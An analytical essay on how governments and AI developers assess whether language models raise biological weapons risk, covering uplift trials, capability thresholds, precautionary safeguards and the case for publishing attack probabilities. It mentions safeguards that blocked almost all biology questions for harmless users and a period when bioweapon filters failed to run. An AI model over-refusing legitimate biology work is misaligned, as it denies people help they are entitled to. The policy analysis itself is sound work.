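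*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies the Chinese framework of almost the same name, acknowledges that its evaluators had no comprehensive uplift studies and no access to the more hazardous private question sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test. They used scores on other benchmarks as a proxy for real-world uplift. Keeping the questions private is sensible, since publishing them could help attackers and would let developers train models on the answers, but it means that evaluators in different countries may be measuring different things.

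### Real weapons on paper, harmless work in the laboratory

Studies by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic covered real weapons but assessed only written work, while Hong and colleagues tested hands-on skill with harmless materials. Larger samples won't solve this problem, because the law and the danger involved prevent a trial of hands-on skill with real weapons.

Precautions against misuse make even the paper trials less realistic. OpenAI based each of its five tasks on a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into one working plan. That was responsible, but participants never had to make the stages fit together, which may be one of the hardest parts. OpenAI also kept most of the tasks and marking schemes secret.

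A harmless proxy task can be easier than a real attack. Hong's participants had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory stocked with materials. Unlike a real attacker, they didn't have to buy anything suspicious, hide what they were doing or combine the separate steps into one project.

The trial may also have been harder than a real attempt in some respects. A determined attacker could take more than eight weeks, practise at home, recruit a trained friend, and learn to get better answers from the model. Participants couldn't study the tasks outside their sessions, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. Nobody knows whether these differences roughly cancel out, so the trial's results could overstate or understate how much AI would help an attacker.

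### Which assessments used which evidence

| Assessment | Main evidence | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| UK Annex B, 2023 | Intelligence, research, expert insight and open sources | Very little, as it has no footnotes |
| Interim international report, May 2024 | A few early uplift studies | Published methods and results |
| NTIA report on open models, July 2024 | RAND's exercise, in the section on language models | The design and scores, but not the plans |
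| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | OpenAI's tests of o1 | OpenAI's summary results |
| National Academies, March 2025 | Published research on biological AI tools | Most of it |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Its own tests and novice trials | Summary figures only |
| International report, February 2026 | Anthropic's trial, the Virology Capabilities Test and developers' benchmark scores | Methods in outline and summary results |
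| US annual threat assessments and UK risk registers | Intelligence and classified assessments | The conclusions only |

The most recent international report came out a few weeks too early to use the two trials of February 2026, Hong's and Zhang's. It mentions Hong's trial, which the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund, but the results had not yet been reported. With them, the report could have compared Hong's large trial, which found no significant effect on its main measure, with Anthropic's much smaller one. It could also have cited Zhang's results, which are more alarming.

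Hong's trial is the easiest of the uplift studies to trust. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial and their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI, so they couldn't pick whichever result looked best. They consulted the two funders on the advisory board, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, on parts of the design, but neither controlled it.

The developers' own tests are much harder to check. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, criticises developers for revealing too little for outsiders to know exactly what some evaluations measure. Developers also decide what to test and when to stop.

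The phrase "could not rule out" came partly from the developers' own rules. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic had committed to stronger safeguards for any model that reached a capability threshold or that it had not yet determined to be far enough below one. Under such a rule, missing evidence is enough to trigger the safeguards. When an international panel repeats that developers could not rule out a danger, it is reporting both what their tests showed and how they applied their policies.

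Officials also rely on expert opinion, which people rarely get to check. Hong's trial is an exception, because specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted its results. They expected 12% of novices to finish the central tasks without AI and 27% with it, but the true figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. They had overestimated the novices and especially the benefit of AI. The specialists underestimated novices at growing cells, which they expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. More than half of the people with only the internet managed it. This is one set of predictions about one trial, so it doesn't discredit expert judgment, but it is a good reason to want more support for a claim than the fact that some experts believe it.

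Past attacks are another source of evidence. Mouton and colleagues cite the Global Terrorism Database, which records 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons out of 209,706 attacks over 50 years. That is about 0.02%, though they print it as 0.0001%, probably because they rounded the fraction down and then added a percent sign. The 36 attacks killed nine people in total, an average of 0.25 each.

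This record fits the view that biological weapons are hard to make and use, but it doesn't show which part is hard. RAND's researchers say the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed because the cult poorly understood the bacterium it was using, a problem that a good chatbot might fix. OpenAI found that dangerous information was already easier to find online than it had expected, and concluded that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back.

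Intelligence agencies may know more about which skills attackers lack, from failed plots and secret programmes. RAND used no classified information and didn't need researchers with security clearances, which made its study easy to publish. But without the classified evidence, people who design public trials may spend months measuring a skill that real attackers already have, or leave out the one they usually lack. Officials with access to that evidence could tell researchers which skills to test without revealing how they know.

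### The sceptics' case and the reply to it

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a research review published in December 2024, argues that governments had gone further than the evidence supported. It examines whether anyone had shown that a specific AI model could increase biological risk, and concludes that popular concerns were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". It also argues that nobody had a settled account of how AI would increase the risk. Without one, researchers can't be sure they are running the right tests, and governments can't tell whether a given safeguard would help.

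This was a fair description of 2024. The two best-known controlled trials had found no significant effect, and much of the rest of the debate was about what answers models could give. But "not supported" is easy to misread as "false". RAND's interval included a gain of almost a point, and OpenAI said its sample was large enough to detect only very large effects.

The studies may have missed real effects, because safeguards blocked many of the RAND teams' questions, the samples were small, and the law kept researchers away from the actual weapons. People who worried about AI could cite these limits in reply to the findings. But the limits explain only why a study might miss an effect and give no reason to think that the effect exists. Someone could use the same argument to dismiss any reassuring result.

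If safeguards and small samples hid an effect in the 2024 trials, studies that dealt with those problems should find one. Anthropic removed the safeguards and saw much better written plans, and Zhang and colleagues found a large gain on computer-based tasks. Newer models probably account for some of this, so these results don't prove that the 2024 trials missed something. Laboratory evidence for an effect has been weaker so far. Hong and colleagues switched off the filters and recruited 153 people, but the effect was still much smaller than they had planned for.

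The sceptics' conclusion is out of date for written work but still reasonable for laboratory work, at least with 2025 models. The strongest part of the reply is still that no lawful trial can show how well people would do with a real weapon.

RAND has since published the opposite view from its 2024 report. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They rely on examples of the guidance models give, which show that the information is available from a chatbot. Without a comparison group, the examples can't show how many more people would succeed because of it.

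Epoch AI takes a position in between. It thinks Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards, but it doesn't think the developers' tests are strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, mainly because the tests reveal so little. These views are consistent because a company can take a precaution against a plausible danger without claiming to have proved it, as long as officials who later cite the precaution don't treat it as proof.

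A larger laboratory trial would settle more than further debate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as the Hong trial had. Each participant would need weeks of laboratory time.

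## From what a model can do to how likely an attack is

An analyst needs several more numbers, most of them about people, to turn the result of an uplift trial into a yearly probability of attack.

### The steps in between

For an AI-enabled biological attack to succeed, someone must want to attack and choose biology over a gun or a bomb, which very few attackers do. They must get useful answers from a capable model, either despite its safeguards or by running an open one, and those answers must help them do something they would otherwise have failed at. They must still obtain materials, make the agent and release it effectively, all without suppliers, neighbours or police noticing.

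*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the sceptical review from 2024, describes the middle of this chain in more detail. An attacker with a malicious intention forms an idea, turns it into data such as a pathogen's genome, turns the data into a live organism, and then has to grow, test and disperse it. The review argues that attacks could remain unlikely even if chatbots made information easier to get, because better information mostly helps with the early stages. It found no study of how better information affects the later stages. Hong's laboratory trial has since tested part of that link, using harmless materials.

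The review also cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials needed to make a biological weapon. If that is roughly right, almost none of the people who could make one have tried, so attacks must be rare partly because few capable people want to carry them out. AI could greatly increase the number of capable people, but nobody knows whether the additional people would be as peaceful as trained biologists.

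### The same doubling in four settings

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new model raises from 5% to 10% the share *s* of attackers who could make a working agent if they had the materials. Let *r* be the share of those attackers who also get past the remaining obstacles, such as buying materials, releasing the agent and avoiding the police, and let *N* be the number of serious attempts in a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in the year is 1 − (1 − *sr*)ᴺ.

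| Attempts a year (*N*) | Share that pass the remaining obstacles (*r*) | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 20 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 2 | 20% | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| 20 | 20% | 18% | 33% | 15 points |

The same doubling adds 150 times as much risk in the last row as in the first. In the first three rows, the risk would be a "remote chance" on the British yardstick both before and after the doubling.

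The risk in the last row would also rise to 33% if the number of attempts doubled from 20 to 40 and the model gave attackers no help. No test of a model would detect that change. If the model did help, but safeguards kept 90% of attackers from getting any of that help, average technical success would rise only from 5% to 5.5%, and the risk in the last row from 18% to about 20%.

One weakness of the formula is that it treats the steps as unrelated. Suppose 10% of groups can do the laboratory work and 10% can get the materials. If these abilities are independent, 1% of groups can do both, but if the same well-organised groups have both abilities, the figure is 10%. An analyst who multiplies averages could easily underestimate the risk from the few groups that are good at every step.

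### The "cannot rule out" rule

AI developers can decide on safeguards without estimating how likely an attack is. They test whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Under the rule Anthropic followed in 2025, if the company couldn't tell whether a model had reached the threshold, it gave that model the same protections as one that clearly had.

Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold for these protections covered models that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. But after releasing the earlier model, the company had already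 decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced one, even if it hadn't established that they were necessary, because it wanted to be ready and to get some practice. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how Opus 4 performed in tests than it seems. Anthropic also reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests were reassuring.

OpenAI made a similar choice that July for ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT agent system card* classed the model as "High" in biology while stating that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. One OpenAI employee said that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). The next month, the system card for *GPT-5*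 gave the same reason in almost the same words.

OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT Agent as High may not reflect a jump in ability. *ChatGPT Agent*, an ailabwatch newsletter post on companies' safety claims, found that the model performed much like earlier ones on OpenAI's tests, including o3, which OpenAI hadn't classed as High.

Google DeepMind set an early alert below its actual threshold. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model reached the alert in August, and that the company added safeguards while it studied whether the model had also reached the threshold. The company noted that the knowledge tested by its multiple-choice questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, and that a real attacker would face bottlenecks such as access to restricted materials.

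It makes sense to act this way because a developer can remove an unnecessary safeguard later but can't undo an attack. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for classing its model as High without definitive evidence. But the rule has drawbacks. Anthropic launched a 2026 model, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked, which must have frustrated many people with harmless questions.

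### What Anthropic found in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

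Anthropic is not certain that its models have reached the lower threshold, CB-1, so the usual summary, that they have reached it but not the higher one, is too strong on the first point. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and that it had "conservatively" treated earlier, weaker models as if they did. It had described as "limited" the help that Claude Sonnet 5 gave to people who couldn't otherwise make chemical or biological weapons, though it was uncertain about this. It still gave Sonnet 5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

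By October, Anthropic was treating even Claude Haiku 5.5, its new small, fast model, as meeting CB-1, based only on automated tests (Anthropic, 2026). When a developer treats all its new models as meeting a threshold, outsiders can no longer use that threshold to tell which of them is more dangerous.

In June, Anthropic called its conclusion that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to *Claude Fable 5*, an online copy of the system card. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later version, noted that the conclusion depended heavily on tests run by people, which are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat.

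The definition of CB-2 had also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies, reports that the earlier wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording is about replacing a world-leading specialist, which sounds much harder. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the old wording but not the new one, so "not crossed" may mean different things before and after the change.

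The table sets the main decisions side by side.

| Model | Date | What the threshold requires | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Significant help with CBRN weapons for people with basic scientific training | Undetermined; protections added |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Meaningful help for a novice in causing severe biological harm | No definitive evidence; treated as High |
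| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | A substantial increase in a low-resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties | Alert reached; threshold undetermined |
| Claude Opus 5 (CB-1) | July 2026 | Significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds | Treated as reached |
| Claude Opus 5 (CB-2) | July 2026 | Replacing world-leading specialists in developing new weapons | Not crossed |

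None of these entries estimates how likely an attack is. They also don't describe the products as sold, because the thresholds concern what a model could do without its safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, for example, defines its thresholds as levels that may pose a heightened risk "absent mitigation measures".

Anthropic came closer to stating a likelihood in July, when it wrote that its safeguards made catastrophic risk from known weapons "low but still not negligible". In April, it had called the risk "very low but not negligible" for an earlier model, according to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary. The company seems to have become more worried, but outsiders can't tell by how much because it didn't give a probability range or time period for either phrase.

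### How a precaution becomes evidence

The October 2025 and February 2026 international reports both include developers' 2025 safeguards in their evidence on biological risk, so readers could take these safeguards as another sign that attacks are becoming more likely.

A developer's decision to add safeguards is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous if the developer often adds them to models that don't need them. In a hypothetical example, officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model would give novices serious help. They know that the developer adds safeguards to 95% of models that would give such help and 60% of models that wouldn't. If the developer adds safeguards to this model, the officials should raise their estimate to about 28%. If the developer added them to only 5% of models that wouldn't give such help, the estimate should rise to about 83%. In either case, the officials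 would learn only about the model's abilities, not about how many people want to use it in an attack.

The news media can drop the distinction. Less than a week after ChatGPT agent launched, Semafor ran the headline *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). The article's first sentence softened this to "might raise".

Some sources also repeat one another's evidence. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* relied heavily on OpenAI's tests of o1 when it said that AI was lowering some barriers to these weapons. In May, Anthropic quoted that statement to explain why it was adding protections to Opus 4. In October, the panel's First Key Update reported those protections as a new development. Anthropic also had new test results of its own, but anyone who counts OpenAI, the panel and Anthropic as three independent sources is counting some of the evidence twice.

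Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the 2026 threat assessment by American intelligence agencies to show that hostile actors exist. That assessment is mainly about governments with weapons programmes, and it doesn't link AI to biological weapons. It supports concern about states but adds little on the beginners whom CB-1 is about. Officials get their evidence of ability from the companies, which in turn rely on officials for evidence of intent, and neither group has published an estimate that combines the two.

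### The case for reporting only ability

Many researchers would say that nobody should try to combine assessments of what a model can do with assessments of attackers' intent. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat a test of it and argue about whether the test was fair. Intent is secret, and it can change in a week if a new leader takes over a group. Safeguards take much longer to build, so it makes sense to base them on what a model could do for an attacker, whoever that is.

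Errors in the estimates also multiply. Suppose an analyst estimates four steps of the chain and gets a yearly risk of 0.5%, but each estimate could be three times too high or too low. If all four were off by that much in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 81. Independent errors would partly cancel, so a factor of about nine would be more typical, giving a range from 0.06% to 4.5%. A minister who saw only the 0.5% figure would greatly overestimate how much the analyst knew.

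Publishing the reasoning behind a judgment of likelihood might help attackers. Anthropic withheld details of the threats it had prioritised in 2025, to avoid making attempted misuse more likely. It also listed the number of potential attackers among its uncertainties.

The most developed version of this approach is a list of abilities to test for. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) argue that testers should look for "capabilities of concern" instead of checking models against lists of pathogens or imagined plots. Their categories come from US rules on dangerous research, which already cover experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. For each kind of experiment, the paper gives examples of what an AI model might do to achieve the same result. Only one of these examples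 had been fully achieved and validated when they wrote.

A list of pathogens is easier to follow, but it goes out of date when a tool can combine parts of several organisms or design something new. Pannu and colleagues propose testing first for abilities that could lead to a pandemic, because the harm from toxins and from pathogens that don't spread between people is self-limiting. They also want developers and governments to decide in advance which test result triggers which response, so that a company can't change the threshold after seeing its scores.

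The approach suits specialised biological models, which can't take the question-and-answer tests designed for chatbots. Some evaluations would need harmless proxy tasks, because checking whether a design works means making it, which could cause an accident. According to the paper, finding that most models lack these abilities would also be very informative.

Naming specific capabilities would make officials' worries much clearer than a phrase such as "could assist", but officials would still have to consider likelihood. The paper defines a threshold as the increase in capability that poses "an unacceptable level of risk". Deciding what is unacceptable requires some view of how many people would misuse the capability and how often they would succeed. The paper's ranking also puts severity ahead of frequency, as it acknowledges. That is reasonable for preventing pandemics, but it gives low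 priority to crude toxin plots like the one in India, which are the kind people attempt. The same capability can also do good. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a later paper, gives the example of a model that designs antibodies against flu but could also be misused to improve a virus.

### The case for probabilities

A finance ministry has to compare biological attacks with other dangers, which it can't do from test scores. Suppose a natural pandemic has a 2% chance of happening each year, and an AI-enabled attack would do the same damage. With the same money, the government could either cut the harm from natural pandemics by 5% or halve the chance of such an attack. Halving the chance of an attack is better only if that chance is above 0.2% a year. A finding that a model outscores 94% of virologists doesn't show whether it is.

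Lawmakers face the same problem when they decide how much to inconvenience legitimate biologists. If they order safeguards without estimating the risk, they are still assuming it is high enough to justify the inconvenience. Publishing an estimate would let critics challenge that assumption.

People still form estimates when officials decline to give a figure, and those officials have no way to correct readers who take "could" to mean about 50%, as Wark's analysts often did. A published range of 0.06% to 4.5% would be embarrassingly wide, but those readers would at least know that the official view was far below 50%.

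Reports on ability can also miss large changes in danger. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not run on some of its traffic for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The lapse didn't make the models more capable, but it removed one of the barriers between them and a possible attacker. Contractors are probably a low-risk group, so the added danger may have been small. Still, a regulator who looked only at capability tests wouldn't have noticed the change.

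Companies and testing institutes have good reason to report only what a model can do, since they know little about attackers and would mostly be guessing. Governments have much less reason to stop there, because their intelligence agencies already judge intent in secret. British officials use such judgments to publish likelihood bands for CBRN attacks in the national risk register, without naming any group. They could also publish a grid like the one in the worked example, with their own ranges for attempts and obstacles, and update it when a testing institute reports a new success rate. Readers could then see whether the estimate had changed because of the models or the attackers.
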